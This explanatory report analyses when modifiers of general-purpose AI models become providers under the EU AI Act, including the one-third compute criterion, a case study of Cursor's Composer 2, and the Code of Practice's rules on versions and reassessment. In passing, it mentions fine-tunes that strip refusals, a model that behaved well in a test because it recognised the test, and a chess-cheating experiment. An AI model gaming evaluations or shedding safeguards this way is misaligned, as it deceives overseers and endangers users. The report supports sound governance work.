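The EU AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose AI models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, people may modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but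 the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a criterion for this.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, request the recall of a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

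The rule for modifiers appears unchanged since 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a late-July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, lists the changes that the Digital Omnibus made to the Act that month, and none concerns people who modify general-purpose models. The update gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025. No public decision seems to have applied the rule to a named company yet.

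### One model for its original developer

The Commission interprets "model" broadly for the original developer. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities, and includes everything the provider later does with the model or has others do on its behalf, even after release. In the January example, the developer's updated snapshot is therefore still legally the same model.

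The Commission chose this approach because distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to distinguish one model from another. The definition seems wide enough to cover a developer's own distilled versions, since one of the Commission's counting rules allows for the teacher and student in distillation to be the same model.

A developer could thus double the compute used to train its model and still have the same model, while an outsider who increased it by half would probably have created a new one. This difference makes sense if the purpose is to assign duties, because the original developer already has them. The Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess that risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, so an old assessment does not stay valid just because the model counts as the same one. Developers also have to keep counting compute, because a provider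 must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that further training will take a model's total past 10²⁵ FLOP.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission cites the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. As an indicative criterion for a significant change, the Commission uses

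compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

It is not always obvious who the modifier is. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, an important factor may be who controls the weights, which is usually the developer.

Because the one-third threshold is "indicative", a change could be significant below it or not significant above it. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary, significance must still be judged case by case. Someone who used a few hundred examples to train a very capable model not to refuse requests would use far less than a third of the compute, but the Commission could still argue that this had significantly changed the systemic risk.

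If the original model had no systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The provider must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and content summary need to cover only the data it added. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative. Releasing the model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic information public, removes the duties to document it and appoint a representative, but the provider still needs a copyright policy and content summary.

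If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model is also among the most capable. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk, including risk assessment. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not support this argument, because the Commission treats them as ways of reducing a systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

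The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change a model enough to matter to authorities and to companies that build on it, and to use enough data to justify the copyright duties. For models with systemic risk, it adds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and worst-case fine-tuning is one way to try to predict them. If the original model has no systemic risk, neither its provider nor a modifier who stays below the threshold has a duty to assess such risk.

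### What a third amounts to

Consider a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the Commission's approximation, its training took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of the original model's training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train all its weights on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/50,000 of that threshold.

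The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the training achieves. In one of its examples, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and a utilisation of 50%. At those rates, 1,000 chips would finish the fine-tuning in about a minute and a half but would need 49 days to reach the threshold. If a chip costs $2 an hour, the longer run would cost about $2.4 million. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion in 2025 and described it as primarily forward-looking.

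It made the threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models alike. Training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number of FLOP would allow less modification of large models. With a relative threshold, the number of parameters cancels out:

(6 × P × D_added) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_added / D_original

For ordinary further training, the criterion therefore compares token counts. The threshold depends on how many tokens the original model was trained on, not on the model's size. The Commission's list of small models includes one with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and another with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens. A modifier could add 12 trillion tokens to the smaller model before reaching the threshold, but only 4 trillion to the larger one. The Commission gives no reason to think that the same extra training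 would change the smaller model less.

### When the original figure is unknown

If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute the original model's training took, and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission generally considers a model that generates language, images or video to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP.

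The fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary rule:

| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the original compute | Fallback line |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no systemic risk | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

A company that adds 10²⁵ FLOP to the largest model in the table adds compute equal to 10% of the original, well below the one-third threshold. But if the company doesn't know the original figure, it has used three times the fallback amount and may have to carry out a full systemic risk assessment. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the fallback lowers the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion.

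Whether a modifier has duties can therefore depend on how open the original developer is, even though that openness makes no difference to the modified model. A person who downloads a model can work out the number of parameters from the weights but not the number of training tokens. Some caution about unknown models is reasonable, but a modifier can only avoid the stricter fallback threshold by getting information that the original developer may prefer to keep secret. A modifier with a usable estimate does not need the fallback, and the estimate does not have to be very precise.

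### Errors near the line

Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a figure accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. They also have to document their assumptions. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a reported 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the original could mean anything from 4.41 × 10²⁴ to 8.19 × 10²⁴. A modification reported at exactly the line, 2.1 × 10²⁴, could have taken between 1.47 × 10²⁴ and 2.73 × 10²⁴. The true ratio would then lie somewhere between

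1.47 / 8.19 ≈ 18% and 2.73 / 4.41 ≈ 62%

With errors this large in both figures, any reported ratio from 18% to 62% could be on the wrong side of one third. For this model, that range corresponds to adding 2.7 trillion to 9.3 trillion tokens.

The errors will often partly cancel. If a modifier uses the same formula for both figures, a mistake in the number of parameters changes both by the same proportion and leaves the ratio unchanged. A typical fine-tune uses thousands of times less compute than the threshold, so the margin of error makes no difference to it. The margin matters for the few companies that add compute on the scale of pre-training, and they have the resources to measure it carefully.

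### What counts as training compute

In the guidelines, "training compute" has two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for checking whether a model belongs to that class, it means cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

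Cumulative compute includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because that data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Compute used to train a distillation teacher does not count either, but compute used to train weights that are merged into the model does. Operations count equally whether they use 16-bit or 4-bit numbers.

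Suppose a company has a private teacher model with 400 billion parameters write 3 trillion tokens and trains the 70-billion-parameter model on the best trillion. At two operations per parameter for each token, the teacher's writing takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the training itself takes 4.2 × 10²³. The table compares this with other changes to the same model, for which the line is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Modification | Compute for parameter updates only | Cumulative compute added |
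|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of public text | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training on a trillion private tokens from the teacher | 4.2 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| The same training, with all the teacher's text published | 4.2 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | Almost none | Almost none |
| Merging with another model of the same size and training | Almost none | Up to 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

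The original model here has no systemic risk, so the narrower count should apply. Under that count, the company that trains on the teacher model's text reaches only a fifth of the threshold. Under the cumulative count, it would exceed the threshold by about a third, but publishing the teacher's text would bring it back under without changing the modified model.

Neither count includes the teacher's own training. If the teacher also learned from 15 trillion tokens, that training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than anything else in the example. Leaving it out is practical, because otherwise a small student of a very large teacher could count as one of the most capable models in the world. But as DeepSeek's students showed, a strong teacher can contribute a great deal with very little extra compute.

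### What this leaves unclear for merges

A merge adds almost no compute to the narrower count. The cumulative count is less clear, because the Commission's rule on merged weights covers only the total compute of the resulting model. The Commission does not explain whether the second parent's training also counts as compute "used for the modification". If it does, a hobbyist who uses a laptop to merge two equally trained models with systemic risk has used 100% of the original compute and becomes a provider who must notify the Commission. If it doesn't, the hobbyist has used almost no compute.

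The lenient reading fits better with the Commission's expectation that few current modifications would meet the criterion, because people often publish merged models. It also fits the aim of the rule, since a company that merges two existing models has not done much training itself.

Most merged models have parents that share a base model, and the Commission does not say whether to count the base's compute once or once for each parent. If the base took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting it for each of two parents gives 1.26 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Counting it once leaves the total at about 6.3 × 10²⁴, and this seems more sensible because the pre-training happened only once. The Commission also does not specify which parent is the "original model" when the parents have different histories.

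### What changed after the consultation

Three months before the guidelines, the Commission AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* took a different approach and proposed fixed compute thresholds for modifications. A modifier would have become the provider of a general-purpose model after using roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the 10²² FLOP threshold then proposed for general-purpose models. The threshold for systemic-risk duties was roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

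A third of 10²² FLOP is enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model on about 8 billion tokens. The final rule allows 5 trillion, or 630 times as many. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the final threshold is ten times the proposed one, but the proposed threshold still applies to a modifier who does not know how much compute was used to train the original model.

The AI Office had proposed a second way for a modifier to take on the duties that come with systemic risk. These duties would have applied if the original model was below 10²⁵ FLOP, the modification brought the total above that threshold, and the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office pointed out that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model for systemic risk. The final guidelines contain no separate rule for this case. Suppose an original model took 9 × 10²⁴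 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the modification is only 22% of the original, so the modifier is not a provider under the one-third criterion. The same can happen with any original between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, although the Commission could still find that a particular modification in this range was significant.

The AI Office had also wanted to treat an original developer's update of its own model as a distinct model if the update exceeded the same fixed thresholds and, for the systemic-risk duties, significantly changed the systemic risk. The threshold now applies only to downstream actors, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts. Orrick also expects original providers to consider new licence terms for modifications, for example to obtain information about the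 modified model's performance.

### Does Composer 2 cross the line?

At least one commercial model appears to be far above the one-third threshold. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. After users noticed references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. In a statement reproduced on a programming blog (Willison, 2026), Moonshot described continued pre-training and "high-compute" reinforcement learning under an authorised commercial partnership.

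eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes the share that matters. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, and that the rest came from Cursor's training. If the base took an amount B, Cursor added 3B. The line is at B/3, so Cursor exceeded it ninefold. To fall below it, the base would have to account for more than three quarters of the total.

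The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the claim slightly differently, as a quarter of the pre-training. Cursor's own training would still be much larger than a third of Moonshot's. Both versions rest on an executive's rough statement, but that statement would have to be very wrong for Cursor's training to fall below a third.

The rules on which compute counts leave a little more doubt. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted realistic coding tasks and Cursor updated all its parameters based on how well it did. If Kimi K2.5 had no systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts, so the Commission might exclude the compute used to generate the attempts.

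That exclusion would have to remove 89% of Cursor's compute to bring it below the threshold. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so if Cursor trained on every token its model generated, generating the attempts would account for only about a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute. Attempts that were generated but discarded would raise that share, but it seems implausible that generation made up 89% of all Cursor's training compute.

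Cursor also fits the description of a downstream modifier. It ran the training and sent the updated weights to a hosting partner, so it evidently controlled them. A partnership with Moonshot does not by itself mean Cursor was acting on Moonshot's behalf. If Cursor offers its editor in the EU, building the model into the editor would probably count as placing the model on the market.

Cursor's best argument might be that Composer 2 is no longer general-purpose, since Cursor says it specialised the model entirely on coding. In the consultation, the AI Office gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might fall outside the rules. The final guidelines omit that example, and Composer 2 is a weaker case than a code-only model because it started from a general model and can answer questions, write plans and search the web.

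Composer 2 may even belong to the higher class. If Kimi K2.5 accounts for a quarter of the total, Composer 2 passes 10²⁵ FLOP once Kimi's own training exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, so putting the full count in the formula would overestimate the compute about 32 times. With 32 billion active parameters, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 13 trillion training tokens. That amount is plausible, since three of the small models on the Commission's list had 18 trillion or more. If Composer 2 passed 10²⁵ FLOP and Kimi K2.5 did not, Cursor would be the first company in the chain with a duty to assess systemic risk.

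Cursor's results suggest that the modification changed the model's capabilities. In its own tests, Composer 2 scored 61.3% on a benchmark based on Cursor engineers' work, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, is less clear. Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's setup, but Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi in its own setup. All three tests measure programming skill, so they provide little evidence about how the risks changed in other fields.

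Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that the successor, Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from the same Kimi checkpoint and that Cursor's training made up an even larger share of its total compute, at 85%. That is about 5.7 times the compute used to train the base model, or 17 times the one-third threshold. As a provider, Cursor would have to publish a summary of the data it added, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists this data as undisclosed.

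Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both derive from a pre-training run by Moonshot, but Cursor did not build Composer 2.5 by updating Composer 2. The Commission does not explain when a model's lifecycle begins for a modifier that has become a provider, so it is unclear whether Cursor would have to document one model or two.

### Legal certainty and changed risk

The criterion's main advantage is that a modifier can apply it before training starts, using only two numbers and no test results or secret questions about weapons. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes can be fairly confident that it has not become a provider. A company that does cross the line has probably spent enough on compute that it can also afford the paperwork. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives legal certainty as the aim, and the criterion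 achieves this for most modifiers.

Measuring behaviour directly would be more accurate but harder to turn into a rule. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two options: test the original and modified models extensively and compare them, or use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as compute or the amount of data. A proxy is useful only if it predicts changes in behaviour, which they recommend checking with experiments. The Commission calls compute an imperfect measure of capabilities. It justifies the one-third figure with an expectation about large modifications but cites no experiments.

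Compute is least reliable as a guide to risk for small modifications, since even a tiny one can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Falling below the one-third threshold is therefore no evidence that an earlier risk assessment still applies to the modified model.

The criterion can also be too permissive towards large modifications of the biggest models. A company that adds 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model trained with 10²⁶ stays below a third and, by the indicative criterion, has no duties as a provider, even though a company that trains a new model with only 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have created a systemic risk. At the chip speed and price used above, that modification would cost about $34 million, which is more than OpenAI assumed its worst-case attacker could spend (a budget in the millions of dollars).

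The original provider remains responsible for assessing its own model, so the Commission's approach works best if that provider can anticipate what others will do with up to a third of the compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that it can. They know of no technique for bounding how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they are sceptical that researchers will develop one soon. OpenAI's exercise with gpt-oss bounded capabilities in only two fields, for a particular budget, rather than behaviour in general.

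If several modifiers in a row each add 30% to the compute of the version they receive, and the Commission treats that version as the original, none of them reaches the one-third threshold. After five rounds, however, the model's total training compute is 3.7 times the initial amount. Measuring every modification against the first model would prevent this, but it could make the fifth modifier responsible for training done by the other four.

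Some improvements to a model barely count toward the EU's threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach the capabilities of the most advanced models while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers. It also points out that the EU's threshold imposes no duty based on that last kind of compute. A modifier could train a model briefly to reason for longer, and most of the extra compute would then be used when people run the model.

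Authorities would also struggle to check a modifier's compute figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), compute rules in the EU and elsewhere rely on developers' reports, which regulators have no independent technical way to verify. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, but neither power lets it directly measure the compute used to train the model.

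Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping the compute threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured look at whether a modification introduces new risks or amplifies existing ones. This could cover a small fine-tune that deliberately removes safeguards. The combined rule would lose some of the certainty that makes the present criterion attractive, because a modifier who accidentally weakens a model's refusals may not find out without testing.

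Hacker and Holweg would also make the party that becomes a new provider under the AI Act a "manufacturer" under EU product liability law, so a poorly chosen threshold for becoming a provider would have more serious consequences. Their proposed division of testing is easier to adopt. The original provider would test the base model under general conditions, and the modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can later run a harmful request through both versions to see whether the modification changed the response.

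## How the EU Code of Practice treats versions and updates of one model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, everything the original developer does with a model after pre-training is part of the same model's lifecycle. An update can therefore undermine a model's risk assessment even though it is legally still the same model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out what a developer should do in that case. Its Safety and Security Chapter, published in July 2025, applies only to models with systemic risk.

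Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that decline do not get the legal certainty it offers, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and says that Meta had not signed. The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a signatory has met them.

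### One model, several versions

In the Chapter's glossary, a "model" may have many versions, which can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. When signatories assess systemic risk, they have to consider together all the versions that contribute to it, including at least:

- the most advanced versions
- the counterparts of those versions with few or no safeguards
- the versions that people use widely.

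Suppose a developer sells a flagship version, gives away a faster one and has fine-tuned a third for a single customer's accounting software. It also keeps an internal copy of the flagship trained not to refuse requests. The developer can use the internal copy to see what the flagship could do for someone who got past its refusals. The free version has the most users, so even a rare bad tendency could do widespread harm. The accounting version is not on the minimum list, and the developer can leave it out of the risk assessment unless it adds to the risk.

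The developer still has to mention the accounting version in its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the Commission's AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must describe all the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ.

When a signatory compares models, however, "model" means a single version, so a favourable comparison covers only the version the signatory tested. This meaning also lets a signatory compare an updated snapshot with its predecessor, although both are legally the same model.

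### What triggers a new assessment

A full assessment has four steps. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must conduct this assessment before the model first reaches the market, and Measures 1.2 and 7.6 determine when it must repeat it.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter tests throughout the model's lifecycle, at points they choose and justify in advance. These tests can be automated and need not meet the Chapter's standards for full evaluations. Signatories also monitor the model after release and take serious incidents into account. If any of this reveals a problem, they must widen or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one.

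METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such points might look like. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it for an imaginary developer and does not present it as a recommendation. The developer would run lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each post-training phase, and before giving the model new tools. A typical fine-tune would not double effective compute, but one done by the developer itself would still lead to tests because it is a post-training phase.

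Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to do a full assessment and update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the model's risk is acceptable. Examples include material changes in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (the tools and other opportunities its surroundings give it). Such changes can come from further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute (the computation a model uses when it answers). New uses, serious incidents and better evaluation methods can also be grounds for an update, so a model may need reassessment even if its weights have not changed.

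Developers also have to write some of their own triggers for updating a Model Report. Each report must list foreseeable conditions under which the case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. A developer might write, for example, that its case depends on the model being unable to complete a certain kind of cyberattack without help. If a later version can, the developer has a reason to update the report, and it accepted that reason before it knew the result.

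The deadline depends on what caused the update. If the developer deliberately changes a model on the market, it has to finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Finally, developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with three exceptions:

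- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report
- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

A hypothetical year for one of a developer's most capable models, released in January after a full assessment, might look like this:

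| Month | Event | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| February | It moves the model to new chips, and the outputs stay identical | Continue its usual monitoring and lighter tests |
| March | Another round of post-training makes the model much better at hacking | Finish a full assessment and an updated report before releasing the new version |
| May | Researchers show that the model behaved well in a key test because it recognised it | Reassess and update the report within a reasonable time |
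| November | Six months have passed since the May report | Update the report again, unless an exception applies |

Even in a full assessment, signatories can reuse the parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. In March, the developer in the table might keep its analysis of how criminals choose targets but would need new evidence about the model's hacking ability. Whether it could also keep its biology results would depend on what else the training had changed.

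Repeating even part of an assessment can take weeks. The Chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations, from designing or adapting the tests to analysing the results. A developer that materially changed its model every month could therefore be assessing it almost all the time.

### Comparing a version with a safe reference model

Appendix 2 offers a less demanding route for models that resemble one with acceptable risk. The developer first needs a safe reference model, which has to meet three conditions:

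- It was on the market before the Chapter's publication, or it has completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Chapter presumes that a developer has sufficient knowledge when it uses one of its own models. It presumes the same for another company's model if the developer has the weights and everything else it would need for a full assessment. Downloading an open-weight model is not enough, because the developer can learn little from the weights about how the model was trained.

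A new version can then count as a similarly safe or safer model if it meets three further conditions:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new version could cause the harm.
- On relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight" benchmarks, all its scores are lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
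- No known difference between the two could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

Developers must add a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what they know about the reference model.

The "similarly safe" status applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a version could have it for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. Signatories always have to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

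If the version qualifies for a given risk, the developer does not have to arrange an independent external evaluation for that risk before release. It also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the version afterwards, including access to its reasoning and to a copy with the fewest safeguards. If the version qualifies for every risk, the developer no longer has to provide the six-monthly updates. The developer is also exempt from publishing a summary of the Model Report, but the text does not specify whether the version must qualify for every risk first.

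Campos, who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of Anthropic training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, its large, medium and small models, together. He says that if Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it will have "very few specific things to do" for them. The Code only partly supports this. Its explicit exemptions concern outside evaluators, regular updates and publication. The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, maintain safeguards, report serious incidents and justify the models' status in a Model Report.

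### A smaller sibling

A smaller model based on an assessed one is the easiest case. Suppose a developer has fully assessed a large model and now wants to release two small versions, one of them with extra training on code. All three use the same filters and have access to the same tools. Their hypothetical scores are:

| Benchmark | Large model | Small version | Small version with extra code training |
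|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 68% | 55% | 55% |
| Hacking challenges | 41% | 29% | 47% |

The ordinary small version scores lower than the reference model on both benchmarks. If the developer knows of no other relevant difference, this version can qualify for both biological weapons risk and cyberattack risk. The version with extra code training can still qualify for biological weapons risk, but its hacking score is 6 points above the reference model's, which is hard to dismiss as minor, so the developer would have to arrange an external evaluation of its cyberattack risk.

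Neither benchmark covers loss of control or manipulation. A weaker model may also have worse propensities, as the chess-cheating experiment by Dubiński and colleagues suggests, so the developer needs separate evidence about them before it can claim the status for loss of control.

A model's smaller size can also create risks that benchmark scores don't reflect. A small model is cheaper to run, so the same budget pays for more copies. The Chapter lists this scalability, the number of users and the way a developer releases a model among the possible sources of systemic risk. If the large model runs only on the developer's servers and the small one is available for download, users can remove the small one's refusals and run it without the filter. If the verdict on the large model depended on that filter, the small version does not qualify, even if its scores are low.

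### A fine-tuned version that refuses less

Now suppose the developer fine-tunes the large model to be more helpful to businesses. Its biology and hacking scores stay the same, but it refuses 71% of requests for help with biological weapons, down from 96%, so it answers about seven times as many as before.

The fine-tuned version could meet the benchmark condition. The developer may also foresee no new way of causing harm, because its scenarios probably already included a novice asking for help with a weapon. The version's status therefore depends on the third condition. If the developer judged the original model's risk acceptable because it refused such requests, a large fall in refusals is a known difference that could materially increase the risk. In that case the version would not qualify, and under Measure 7.6 the developer would have to complete a new assessment before release.

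If the original verdict was instead based on the model being too weak to help a novice, the version could keep its status for biological weapons, provided the margin for error was large enough.

A less careful developer might never measure refusals in the new version, and so have no *known* difference to report. But the status also requires that there be no other reasonable grounds to expect a material increase in risk. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals, so a developer that has just fine-tuned its model has good reason to check. The safety margin is another reason to check, because it has to reflect missing information.

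None of this applies to an outside party that fine-tunes the model with too little compute to count as a provider. The original developer must instead make its safeguards robust enough for how it releases the model, including against fine-tuning attacks.

### What a light comparison can miss

The benchmark condition suits capabilities much better than propensities. "Lower than or equal" makes sense when a higher score means more danger, as on a hacking test. But if a test is scored by the share of harmful requests refused, the fall from 96% to 71% would wrongly count as a pass when the condition is read literally. Developers can fix this by scoring the share of harmful requests answered instead. The Chapter's rules on evaluations cover propensities as well as capabilities, so there is a good case that "relevant" benchmarks should include such a test.

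Light tests could still miss a change in propensities, as the experiments by Clarke and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues showed. A developer that relied on similar tests could in good faith classify a version as similarly safe when it no longer was, and then skip the external evaluation that might have found the problem.

A second weakness is that older models can serve as references without a full assessment under the Chapter. One candidate is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. METR notes that Anthropic added safeguards to this model as a precaution, because it might be able to help novices develop biological weapons. The third condition should prevent Opus 4 from serving as the reference for a new version with the same abilities but weaker safeguards.

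This exemption matters less as models improve. By late 2026, the leading developers' newest models were far more capable than any model from before July 2025, so the older models are mostly useful as references for small or cheap versions. Many of the older models had also gone through their developers' own safety tests, though not necessarily to the Chapter's standard.

A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that its risks were unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. During that time, people may keep using a version whose main evidence of safety no longer holds. However, a serious incident involving the reference model is one of the grounds in Measure 7.6 for updating the reports on similar models, so the developer may have to act sooner.

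The Code also leaves unclear whether a similarly safe model can become a reference for the next version. A newer model must have completed the full assessment to be a reference, but the Code does not specify whether an assessment with some parts left out counts. If such an assessment counts, small increases in risk could add up from one version to the next unless the developer kept the fully assessed model as its reference.

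### How much judgement "materially" leaves

Most of these rules depend on whether a change is "material", which the glossary does not define. If a new version scores 3 points higher on a biology test, one developer might call the change material because its original model was already close to being useful to a novice, while another might call it minor because its model was far below that level. Both could be right, which is an argument against defining "material" as a fixed score increase. But each developer makes the first decision about its own model, and deciding that a change is material could delay a release by weeks.

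The argument for this much discretion is proportionality. Under the AI Act, the Code's measures should be proportionate to the risks, and the Chapter applies this principle to the level of scrutiny at each point in a model's lifecycle. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) links the principle to Measure 1.2, under which the results of lighter tests determine whether a developer needs to run more extensive ones.

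If a developer has one large model and four weaker versions of it, separate external evaluations of all five for the four standard risks would mean 20 evaluations, each lasting perhaps 20 business days. Four would be enough if the weaker versions all qualified as similarly safe. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and the Chapter has a rule for developers that search for one and fail. Time spent confirming that a small model is worse at biology than a large one therefore leaves less time for evaluating the large one.

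This argument is strong for smaller siblings with the same safeguards and form of release, but much weaker for fine-tuned versions of the flagship, because fine-tuning can change propensities without affecting the scores. Testing those versions for refusals and misaligned behaviour would add little work to a light comparison. The Chapter also refers to the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data, which is often the case for propensities.

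### How developers apply the rules

Google signed the Code in 2025 (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses wording close to Measure 7.6. After a post-training run, the company checks whether the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It considers the version's origin, size, types of input and output, and general benchmark scores, and may add light tests of dangerous capabilities. It requires another full capability assessment only if it finds such a gain and believes the gain could materially undermine its case that the risk is acceptable.

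The new version's baseline is the last checkpoint that went through a full capability assessment, which guards against gradual drift.

However, the trigger covers less than Measure 7.6 because it depends on capability. A version with the same capabilities but weaker refusals would not need a new capability assessment. That is reasonable for this step, in which Google DeepMind estimates the risk without safeguards. But the company then has to catch the weaker refusals when it assesses its safeguards, and the framework requires that assessment only for models that have reached a capability threshold.

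*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the framework's clearer account of when Google DeepMind reassesses new versions. It also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This is a serious limitation for decisions about what is "material".

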